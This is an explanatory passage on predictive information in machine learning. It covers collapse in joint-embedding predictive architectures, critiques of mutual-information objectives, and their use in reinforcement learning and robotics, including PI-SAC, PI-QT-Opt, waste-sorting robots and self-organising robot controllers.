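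Suppose a camera photographs the sky over the invented town every day, and random grain covers each picture. Storing a photograph takes thousands of bits, but the past photographs carry only 0.53 bits of information about the future ones. An encoder that outputs 1 for sun and 0 for rain keeps all 0.53 bits, and so does one that copies the whole photograph, grain included. Both encoders maximise predictive information, so which one a network learns depends on the size of the representation, the design of the network and the form of the loss.

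### Predicting a representation without decoys

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, also predicts a representation of the future instead of the raw data, but it has no decoys. An encoder f turns the observation at each moment into a representation, and a predictor g guesses the next representation from the present one. The main part of the loss is the squared error of the guess:

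$$\big\langle\,\|g(f(x_t))-f(x_{t+1})\|^2\,\big\rangle$$

In the version for still images, the network predicts the representation of a hidden part of the picture from the visible part.

The encoder produces both the predictor's input and the target, so it can make the target easy to predict. If f gives the same output for every input, the loss is zero and the representation contains no information. Researchers call this *collapse*.

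Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, replaces the single guess with a probability distribution p over future representations, and claims that lowering the loss effectively maximises the mutual information between present and future representations. The argument rests on a correct inequality:

$$I(z_t;z_{t+k})\;\ge\;H(z_{t+k})+\langle\log_2 p(z_{t+k}\,|\,z_t)\rangle$$

The last term is the negative of the loss, so it rises as the loss falls. The other term is the entropy of the target representation. Huang sets it aside because it depends only on the target encoder, a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

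As an example in which the entropy is free to change, suppose the data consist of two independent Gaussian series with variance 1. The correlation between neighbouring values is 0.9 in the first series and 0.5 in the second, so the lowest possible mean squared errors for predicting each value from the one before are 0.19 and 0.75.

| What the representation contains | Lowest squared error | Information between present and future, bits |
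|---|---|---|
| Both series | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| Only the first series | 0.19 | 1.20 |
| Only the first series, shrunk to a tenth | 0.0019 | 1.20 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the loss falls and the information never rises. Updating the target encoder slowly only delays this. Its weights are a running average of the trained encoder's weights, and if each update keeps 99% of the old average, less than 1% of the starting weights remains after 500 updates. The target encoder then follows the trained encoder.

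Huang also proves that the best solution is never a constant, but the proof assumes that the target encoder still gives different outputs for different inputs, which is false if the target encoder has collapsed too. Huang's loss also penalises target distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution, but this doesn't prevent collapse. The whole loss is lowest when every input has the same target distribution, because the predictor can then match it exactly and the same distribution minimises the penalty for every input. In the algorithm as Huang writes it, gradient descent doesn't adjust the target encoder, so the penalty has no effect on training.

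The claim does hold if something else fixes the distribution of the representation. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, assume a representation of k numbers with a fixed distribution and Gaussian prediction errors of variance σ² in each number. The information between consecutive representations is then

$$I=H-\frac k2\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)-\text{a rounding constant}$$

With H fixed, a smaller error always means more information. If the errors aren't Gaussian, the right-hand side is still a lower bound. Two other papers reach the same condition from different starting points. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) argues that the plain squared error leaves out the covariance terms that would keep the representation spread out, so it is no longer linked to mutual information. *JEDI* (2026) derives an inequality in which a network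 can lower its prediction loss by keeping less information about its inputs.

### Safeguards against collapse

Decoys are one safeguard against a network giving every input the same representation. If it did, the true future would score no higher than the decoys, and the InfoNCE loss would stay at log₂ K for a batch of K.

Another is the *stop-gradient*, which treats the target as fixed at each training step, so the encoder can't lower the loss directly by changing the target. Networks with a slow-moving target encoder use the same idea. A constant output is still a perfect solution, but training is less likely to reach it.

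A third group of methods acts on the statistics of each batch. *Whitening*, for example, makes the outputs vary and removes the correlations between them. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, argue that researchers combine such methods by trial and error, and that a degenerate representation can still satisfy some of them. They prove that a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions gives the lowest error when the task is not known in advance. Their regulariser, SIGReg, projects the representations onto many random directions and penalises each projection's deviation from a bell curve. It needs no decoys, stop-gradient or second encoder, and it brings the representations close to the fixed distribution that the proof by Levy and colleagues requires.

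Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, report that SIGReg doesn't reach its isotropic Gaussian target in practice. They also argue that it shouldn't, because the prediction loss ties a representation vector's length to its direction, but the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Their replacement for SIGReg constrains length and direction separately and matches LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

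A representation can also avoid collapse and still leave out something important. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a JEPA with SIGReg that had to support planning in a scene with two balls, one moving freely and one under the planner's control. Distances between representations had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the free ball's position and of −0.0008 with changes in the controlled ball's position. (A classifier might still recover the missing position, since the test looks only at distances.)

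Text is harder than images for JEPA, according to *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026). The surroundings of a hidden image patch usually narrow down its content, but several words with very different meanings can often fill the same gap in a sentence. An encoder that keeps these words distinct leaves an error that no predictor can remove, while an encoder that merges them loses the differences.

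### An experiment on small images

Hong (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, starts from the definition of predictive information by Bialek and colleagues and asks what a network learns by predicting the next patch of an image. In Hong's model, all the patches depend on a shared factor s, roughly what the picture shows, and each patch adds its own independent noise. It follows that

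$$I(\text{past};\text{next})=I(\text{past};s)-I(\text{past};s\,|\,\text{next})$$

The bag of two coins is an example, with s as the chosen coin. One toss carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin and 0.32 bits about the next toss. The difference, 0.21 bits, is the information the first toss still gives about the coin once the second is known.

Hong assumes that this last term is small for images, so that predicting the next patch requires nearly everything the past reveals about s. The term isn't small for the coins, where a long record of tosses carries 1 bit about the coin but only 0.53 bits about the next toss. Hong concedes that the approximation also fails for images when the next patch is blank background. Hong also concludes that maximising predictive information keeps s and drops the noise. It follows that s is kept, but not that the noise is dropped, because an encoder that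 keeps both does just as well, as with the grainy photographs.

In the experiments, a small six-layer transformer reads an image patch by patch. At each position, it is trained to output a vector that points in the same direction as the next patch's vector, which a single linear layer produces. The loss is the negative cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the lowest possible loss is −1. Hong proves that a constant representation achieves this loss with or without a stop-gradient.

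Hong trained the network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and compared it with three altered versions. One had no stop-gradient, one matched the current patch instead of the next, and one predicted raw pixels. A linear classifier then classified the images from each block's output. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at the best and last blocks.

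| Version | Digits: best block | Digits: last block | Photographs: best block | Photographs: last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.3% | 77.2% | 32.2% | 28.2% |
| No stop-gradient | 60.0% | 60.0% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Matches the current patch | 50.1% | 45.6% | 31.2% | 22.4% |
| Predicts raw pixels | 89.6% | 87.1% | 33.4% | 33.4% |

The version without the stop-gradient and the version with the current patch as target both reached a perfect loss of −1.000, but they gave the worst representations of the digits. The full method's loss on the digits was only −0.926, so choosing a network by its training loss would have meant choosing a bad one. Removing the stop-gradient also reduced the effective number of directions in which the patch vectors vary, from 17.1 to 4.0 for the digits and from 21.0 to 2.1 for the photographs.

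The full method's representations are best in its middle blocks. Hong explains that the last block's output has to resemble a simple function of a single patch, so that block discards what the middle blocks have learned about the whole image. With pixel prediction, quality drops much less after the middle blocks, or not at all.

The experiment supports Hong's warnings about collapse better than it supports the method. A linear classifier on the raw pixels scored 91.6% on the digits, which no version beat, and 32.1% on the photographs, which none beat by much. Hong trained each version only once, for 8 passes over the digits and 16 over the photographs, and presents the results as diagnostics.

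### Does more information mean a better representation?

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, doubt that mutual information explains the success of CPC and similar methods. They cut MNIST digits into top and bottom halves and trained encoders to raise the estimated mutual information between the representations of the two halves. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the representation of the top half. For comparison, a linear classifier gets about 85% right from raw pixels, and small networks trained on the labels get about 94%.

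Some of their encoders were *invertible*, meaning that one can recover the input exactly from the output. The true mutual information between the halves therefore didn't depend on the network's weights. Yet the estimate and the classifier's accuracy both rose during training, so the gain in accuracy can't have come from extra information. They also trained an invertible encoder to make the digits as hard as possible to classify. Accuracy fell below that of raw pixels, although the representation still held all the information. Similarly, a PNG file keeps all the information in an image but is nearly useless to a linear classifier.

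They then varied the critic that scores the pairs. A more flexible critic gives a tighter bound, but the encoders trained with the most flexible critic barely beat raw pixels, and those trained with the simplest one did best. In a third experiment, they held the estimate at a chosen value and changed the encoder architecture. Convolutional encoders clearly beat fully connected ones, although the two do equally well when trained on labels.

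Tschannen and colleagues suggest a different explanation, *metric learning*, which places related items close together and unrelated ones far apart. With a simple critic, the InfoNCE loss is the same as an existing metric-learning loss. On this view, a simple critic helps because it defines a simple notion of distance.

These results show that more mutual information does not always mean a better representation, though more *usable* information still might. With a simple critic, the training objective counts only the information that a simple function can read from the encoder's output, which is also what a linear classifier tests. A flexible critic can do the decoding itself, leaving the encoder little to learn. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, training with a simple critic raises something close to the 𝒱-information for linear rules. The experiments are small, but the argument from invertible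 encoders applies to networks of any size.

A common reply to that argument is to limit the size of the representation. In the town, an encoder that may output only one bit per photograph predicts best by recording sun or rain, which leaves no room for the grain. Such a limit determines which information to keep but not how to arrange it. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that a representation can preserve all the underlying factors and still mix several of them in each of its numbers. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, found that their representations became considerably more useful when the objective accounted for which parts of an image lie near each other. Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, lists prediction as only one of six properties of a good representation, along with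 compactness, orderly change over time, agreement with the observations, insensitivity to irrelevant conditions, and internal structure.

### Predictable features that don't matter

Like DCA, a JEPA can keep predictable features that are irrelevant to the task. Levy and colleagues recount two examples from earlier work. When a small pattern stayed the same throughout each video sequence, it took up most of a JEPA's representation, and when it changed at random in every frame, the network ignored it. Another JEPA, trained on the video game Pong, kept the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball.

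Researchers can reduce this problem by changing the prediction task. In their speech experiments, van den Oord and colleagues tried taking decoys from the same speaker as the true future. A speaker's voice is easy to predict, but it doesn't help distinguish the true future from these decoys, so the encoder gains nothing by storing it. Accuracy for speech sounds rose slightly, from 64.6% to 65.5%. When the decoys came from many speakers but never from the current recording, accuracy fell to 57.3%.

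With same-speaker decoys, InfoNCE is also no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information, because that requires decoys drawn independently from all possible futures. Tschannen and colleagues prove that otherwise the estimate can be too high or too low. With same-speaker decoys, InfoNCE comes closer to measuring the information that past and future share beyond the voice, which is the better target for recognising speech sounds.

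### Unpredictable features that do matter

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built the opposite case. Each image has a small patch in one corner that is light or dark at random, over a background that changes predictably. The patch determines which action earns a reward. A linear classifier could tell from a JEPA's representation whether the patch was light or dark only 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The representation hadn't collapsed, since it varied in about 40 directions. Accuracy was still only 56% when the representation had 1,024 numbers instead of 16. A network trained to reconstruct the image kept the patch perfectly, but it also kept the irrelevant features.

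By the standard of predictive information, the JEPA was right to drop the patch, which carries no information about the future images. Real unpredictable features often do carry such information. In an example from Levy and colleagues, a traffic light is red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides at the next step only if the light is green now. The light alone has no predictive information, and neither does the cyclist, because each is a series of independent coin tosses. Together they have 1 bit, because the light determines what the cyclist does next. A method that ranks features one at a time would drop both.

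Levy and colleagues prove that, for a fixed entropy, an ideal JEPA chooses the set of features that together have the most predictive information. They tested this with a representation of only three numbers. Each image contained two photographs and a light of random colour, and at each step one photograph changed. The more often the light determined which one, the more accurately a classifier could read its colour from the representation. In another test, two pairs of photographs competed for space in the representation. When the researchers made one pair more predictable, the network represented the other pair less well, although nothing about the other pair had changed. The images were artificial and the representation tiny, so the size of these effects in large networks is unknown.

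A feature that belongs to a predictive set may still be left out when capacity is limited. The light and the cyclist together take up 2 bits and have 1 bit of predictive information, while an unchanging background with four equally likely versions also takes up 2 bits but has 2 bits of predictive information. If there is room for only 2 bits, maximising predictive information means keeping the background.

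A feature like Pendharkar's patch, which affects only the reward, needs a different remedy. When Pendharkar added a loss for predicting the reward, the classifier classified the patch perfectly. With reward labels on only 2% of the steps, its accuracy was 77%.

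## Does predictive information help agents learn to act?

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run.

An agent that sees only camera images has to work out which of thousands of pixels matter, and it learns this slowly from reward alone. Choosing good actions usually requires some idea of what will happen next, so researchers have given such agents a second objective of keeping the predictive information in what they see.

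### An extra loss for learning from pixels

Lee, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL*, added this objective to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method, and called the combination PI-SAC. In SAC, a *critic* estimates how much reward will follow an action, and an *actor* learns to choose actions with high estimates, with some randomness so that it keeps exploring.

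In PI-SAC, X is the last three video frames and the next three actions, and Y is the next three frames and their rewards. An encoder turns X into a summary Z. X includes the actions because the agent learns from stored experience. Without them, the encoder would learn what tended to follow a scene under the agent's earlier behavior, instead of what each action causes.

The loss is the *conditional entropy bottleneck*:

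$$\min_Z\;\beta\,I(X;Z\,|\,Y)-I(Y;Z)$$

The first term is the surplus, the information the summary stores about X that cannot be learned from the future. The second is the information the summary gives about the future. β, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for each bit of surplus.

In the invented town, an encoder that records only sun or rain stores 1 bit, with 0.53 bits about the next day and 0.47 bits of surplus. An encoder that copies a grainy 5,000-bit photograph stores the same 0.53 bits about the next day and over 4,999 bits of surplus. Contrastive predictive coding does not favor either encoder, but here, with β = 0.01, the penalty on the surplus is 0.005 for the first and 50 for the second.

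The objective is the information bottleneck with a different price. Everything the summary stores about X is either surplus or information about Y, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising

$$I(X;Z)-\Big(1+\frac1\beta\Big)I(Y;Z)$$

At β = 0.01, one bit about the future is worth 101 bits of memory, and at β = 1 it is worth 2.

Neither term can be computed directly, so Lee and colleagues train two networks. A forward encoder e gives a distribution over summaries from X, and a backward encoder b guesses the summary from Y. The loss for a batch of K examples is

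$$\Big\langle\beta\log\frac{e(z|x)}{b(z|y)}-\log\frac{b(z|y)}{\frac1K\sum_{k}b(z|y_k)}\Big\rangle$$

The first part is large if the past determines the summary much better than the future does, and its average is an upper bound on the surplus. The second part is the InfoNCE estimate, with b as the critic that scores the pairs.

The extra loss trains the image-processing layers that the encoder shares with the actor and the critic, but the actor and the critic don't use the summary itself. Lee and colleagues also tried feeding the summary directly to the actor or the critic, which worked well on simple tasks but less well on running and walking. The actor has to choose its action before later actions are known, so a summary made for it can't depend on them.

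### Results on nine control tasks

The table gives average scores after 100,000 steps on a set of simulated tasks with scores of up to 1,000. CURL also adds a contrastive loss, but that loss matches two crops of the same images. DrQ adds no loss and only shifts the images at random. SLAC learns a model of the environment's hidden state.

| Task | PI-SAC | CURL | DrQ | SLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
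| Ball in Cup Catch | 933 | 769 | 913 | 756 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 816 | 582 | 759 | 305 |
| Cheetah Run | 460 | 299 | 344 | 344 |
| Finger Spin | 957 | 767 | 901 | 859 |
| Reacher Easy | 758 | 538 | 601 | 305 |
| Walker Walk | 514 | 403 | 612 | 541 |
| Cartpole Balance Sparse | 1,000 | – | 999 | – |
| Hopper Stand | 97 | – | 87 | – |
| Walker Stand | 942 | – | 832 | – |

PI-SAC has the highest average on every task except Walker Walk, but several of its leads are well within the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about 150 on Hopper Stand. The extra loss mostly speeds up learning. After 500,000 steps, PI-SAC was still clearly ahead on Cheetah Run (801 against 715 for SLAC and 660 for DrQ), but on Reacher Easy and Walker Walk the best rival was within 8 points. Lee and colleagues chose the number of training updates per step separately for some tasks, and the rival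 systems' networks differed in size from PI-SAC's, so the table compares whole systems rather than isolating the effect of the extra loss.

The experiments that changed one thing at a time are better evidence for predictive information. When the summary had to match a shifted copy of the past frames instead of the future, the agent did as well or worse on all nine tasks. Leaving the actions out of X hurt performance on most tasks, and leaving the rewards out of Y generally did too. The reward result fits Pendharkar's finding that a purely predictive objective drops features that affect only the reward.

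PI-SAC also did about as well on most tasks as a SAC agent that received the exact physical state instead of images. It did much better on Cheetah Run and Finger Spin, so more accurate perception isn't the only benefit.

### How much compression helps

Lee and colleagues then varied β. On Cheetah Run, the surplus at the end of training was about 947 nats (1,370 bits) with no compression (β = 0) and about 6 nats (9 bits) with the best setting, β = 0.01. With β = 1, the surplus was about zero and the agent learned less well. The 947 figure may be too high because it is an upper bound and, at β = 0, the backward encoder is trained only to distinguish the true future from the others in the batch.

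Lee and colleagues cite a theoretical bound as a possible reason why compression helps. Under this bound, each extra bit in a summary requires four times as much training data. The bound must be very loose here, because if it were tight, an agent whose summary holds hundreds of bits would never learn anything.

Compression also helped when the features learned on one task were frozen and used to train a new agent on a harder one, for example from standing to walking. Training a complete new agent on the harder task was still faster. For the cart-and-pole tasks, these experiments left out the random image shifts to make the effect of compression larger.

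### The arm that the agent ignored

In Reacher Easy, where an arm has to reach a target, PI-SAC without image shifts learned hardly better than plain SAC. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the future frames from the summary. The reconstructions showed the target but not the arm.

The target stays in one place during an episode and moves between episodes. Most futures in a batch come from other episodes, so the network can pick out the true one using only the target's position. With 256 examples in a batch, the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed 8 bits. Once the target's position supplied those bits, also storing the arm's position could not reduce the loss further. The arm's position is predictive information too, so the problem is the estimator, not the objective.

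Random shifts of up to four pixels fixed the problem, probably because the target's exact position no longer identified the episode. The shifts were also necessary for Walker Walk and Hopper Stand.

### Robots in kitchens and offices

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PI-QT-Opt*, applied the idea to a real robot arm. They started from QT-Opt, which has a critic but no actor. It samples many actions, keeps those with the highest critic scores, and samples again around them. They added almost the same extra loss to QT-Opt, with the current image, joint readings and action as the past, and the next image, next best action and reward as the future.

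A single network learned 297 kitchen tasks. In 272 of them it had to move one object near another, as in "move the apple near the sponge", in 17 it had to pick up an object, and in 8 it had to knock one over. It trained entirely in simulation, on images that another network had made more realistic. In simulation, the extra loss raised the success rate by a quarter on the training tasks and by 28% on 32 tasks it had not trained on. The table gives success rates on the real robot.

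| Skill | Separate model per skill: QT-Opt | With extra loss | One model for all tasks: QT-Opt | With extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 13.9% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 25.0% |
| Pick | 28.7% | 42.0% | 22.2% | 33.4% |
| Knock over | 36.2% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 52.3% |

The gain appears in all six comparisons, although each figure comes from only three trained models with 50 attempts each, and some of the spreads overlap. The robot still failed in at least three quarters of its attempts to move an object.

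Compression explains only part of this gain. Without compression (β = 0), the agent did slightly worse than with β = 0.01, though the difference was often within the noise, and still slightly better than plain QT-Opt. The base method mattered far more. PI-SAC and SAC both had success rates close to zero on these tasks. Safety limits clip the robot's actions, which blocks the gradients SAC's actor learns from.

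Lee and colleagues also found that their estimate of predictive information was generally higher in successful episodes. This doesn't prove that the information caused the success, since an unusual scene can be both hard to predict and hard to handle.

In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) used PI-QT-Opt to train a fleet of 23 robots that sorted waste at 30 stations in three office buildings. The robots looked for items in the wrong bin and moved them to recycling, compost or landfill. The training data included 9,527 hours of robot experience, most of it from rooms where 20 robots practised on prepared bins.

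On nine difficult scenes recreated from the offices, the robots sorted 84% of the misplaced objects. In two early periods of everyday use, with only 15 and 51 visits to the stations, they cut the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52%. In a third period, with 277 visits and more people in the buildings, they cut it by 39%.

Herzog and colleagues measured what several parts of the system contributed. Sorting success fell from 84% to 70% without memory, to 67% without real-world data and to 59% without an image that marks the misplaced objects. They never removed the predictive-information loss, so although it works in a large system, how much it contributed is unknown.

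### World models and JEPA

A *world model* is a network that simulates the environment so that an agent can plan or practise inside it. The PI-SAC variants that used the summary directly learned faster than Dreamer, which uses a world model, on six of the nine tasks. This is weak evidence about how the two approaches rank now, because the comparison dates from 2020 and Dreamer's developers published a successor in 2023. The approaches have also partly merged. For example, the world model mentioned earlier trains with contrastive predictive coding.

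Other recent work predicts representations of the future without decoys, as a JEPA does. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DT-JEPA*, start from the Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded behaviour. It reads the history and the total reward that the user wants from now on, then outputs an action. Very different futures can have the same total reward, so this number says little about what should happen. DT-JEPA replaces it with a predicted representation of the future:

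1. One encoder summarises the history, and a slowly changing copy of it summarises what actually came next.
2. A predictor learns to output a probability distribution over the second summary, given the first.
3. The transformer chooses its action using the history and a sample from that distribution.
4. For a new task, the agent collects some experience with rewards, and a critic steers the network toward actions that earn more.

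The first three steps of the method need no rewards. Ni and colleagues compared it with eight other methods on 19 data sets of simulated movement and navigation. It had the best average score on 15 of them, including 10 of the 12 movement sets, but on one maze it scored 52.9, while the best of the other methods scored 79.9.

Another experiment tested versions of the system on four simulated bodies with new reward functions. The average score was 66.6 for the ordinary Decision Transformer, 75.8 with a single predicted future and 87.3 for the full method, which predicts a distribution. Removing the critic's guidance from the full method lowered the score to 80.4, so the predicted future seems to matter at least as much as the critic. However, no version removed only the prediction loss, and none of the eight competing methods is a world model like Dreamer.

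Ni and colleagues justify the prediction loss with nearly the same bound on mutual information that Huang used for VJEPA. Like Huang, they leave out the entropy of the target representation, so a lower loss does not guarantee higher mutual information. Requiring the prediction to also help choose actions may prevent the representation from collapsing, but the proof doesn't cover this.

### Robots that maximise their own predictive information

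In the work described so far, the extra loss helped a network keep the predictive information in the agent's sensory stream. The data processing inequality implies that no network can keep more of this information than the stream contains, but a robot can change the stream by moving differently.

The simplest rule is to act so as to maximise the information between one set of sensor readings ("now") and the following one ("next"):

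$$I(\text{now};\text{next})=H(\text{next})-H(\text{next}\,|\,\text{now})$$

The first term rewards varied readings and the second penalises unpredictable ones. A robot that stands still scores zero because its readings don't vary, and one that moves at random scores almost zero because each reading barely helps predict the next. A robot that swings steadily between many positions does well on both terms. *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* reports that Ay and colleagues applied the rule to a simulated robot in 2008 and saw complex exploratory behaviour. Experiments with a chain of wheeled robots found that the predictive information of a single wheel sensor peaked when the robots cooperated and the whole chain could travel effectively.

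A robot that keeps developing new movements never produces a stationary series, and a robot with many joints has too many sensor values to estimate predictive information directly while it moves. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) therefore uses a *time-local* version, the mutual information between the robot's previous and current sensor readings, given its state two steps ago.

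Suppose there is one sensor, and the robot's dynamics multiply any small disturbance by L at each step. The last reading missed its forecast by some noise with variance σ². The current one misses its forecast by L times that noise plus fresh noise, with a total variance of (1 + L²)σ². Someone who knows the last reading has only the fresh noise left to guess, so the information is

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+L^2)\ \text{bits}$$

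For L = 0.9 this is 0.43 bits, the same as the predictive information *rate* found earlier for the Gaussian process. With this short window, the robots in effect maximise a local version of that rate. When the rate is high, each new reading adds a lot of information about the future, so the robot never settles under this rule.

The robot's controller is one layer of artificial neurons that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A second small network learns to predict the next readings as the robot moves. At each step the rule changes the controller's weights to increase L, which makes the movement more sensitive to small disturbances. A neuron near its maximum output hardly responds to changes, which makes L small, so the rule pushes the neuron back to the range where it responds strongly. Martius and colleagues drop the part of the formula that would favour less noisy movement because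 they assume the controller does not affect the noise.

In the simplest case, a single neuron in a loop with its own sensor has two stable outputs. The rule makes the current output less and less stable until the neuron jumps to the other, and then the process repeats.

The most striking example is the Armband, a simulated ring of segments with 18 joints. Each joint has its own neuron, which receives only that joint's reading, so it gets information about the other joints only through the forces in the ring. With fixed weights, the ring hardly moved. With the rule switched on, it began to roll if the weights changed fast enough. It climbed over obstacles, reversed when it met a wall, and stopped as soon as the weights stopped changing. A simulated humanoid, with one controller for all its joints, went through a series of movement patterns that depended on its body and surroundings.

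Martius and Olbrich point out that this drive conflicts with natural movement. In walking, a single phase determines nearly all the joint angles, so the movement is close to one-dimensional. Predictive information at fine resolution grows with the number of dimensions, so maximising it fully would favour movements that use as many dimensions as possible. The working robots avoid this because their learning rule only makes local improvements in predictive information.

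Nothing in the rule concerns a task. The Armband rolls, but it has nowhere to go. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, tested whether the drive helps when there is one, by adding the predictive information of the sensors to the task's reward. They tried three simulated tasks:

- **Swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart.** Small weights on predictive information sped up early learning, but the gain was not significant.
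- **Walking with six legs.** The added term made no noticeable difference. The reward already guided the robot well.
- **Escaping from a walled trap, with reward only outside.** With the highest walls, a six-legged robot learned to escape in about 1,000 rounds of training instead of 5,000. With no walls, it took 250 instead of 500.

Final performance in the trap was equal or worse with the added predictive information term. Maximizing this term also conflicts directly with balancing a pole, because a balanced pole gives nearly constant readings, which have no predictive information.

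Zahedi and colleagues then replaced predictive information with the entropy of the readings alone, which rewards variety and ignores predictability. Entropy did as well as predictive information or better on every task. When rewards are rare, the robot mainly needs to try different things, and rewarding variety alone is enough to make it do so. They conclude that adding predictive information to the reward in this way is not generally advisable, and suggest reducing its weight as training goes on.
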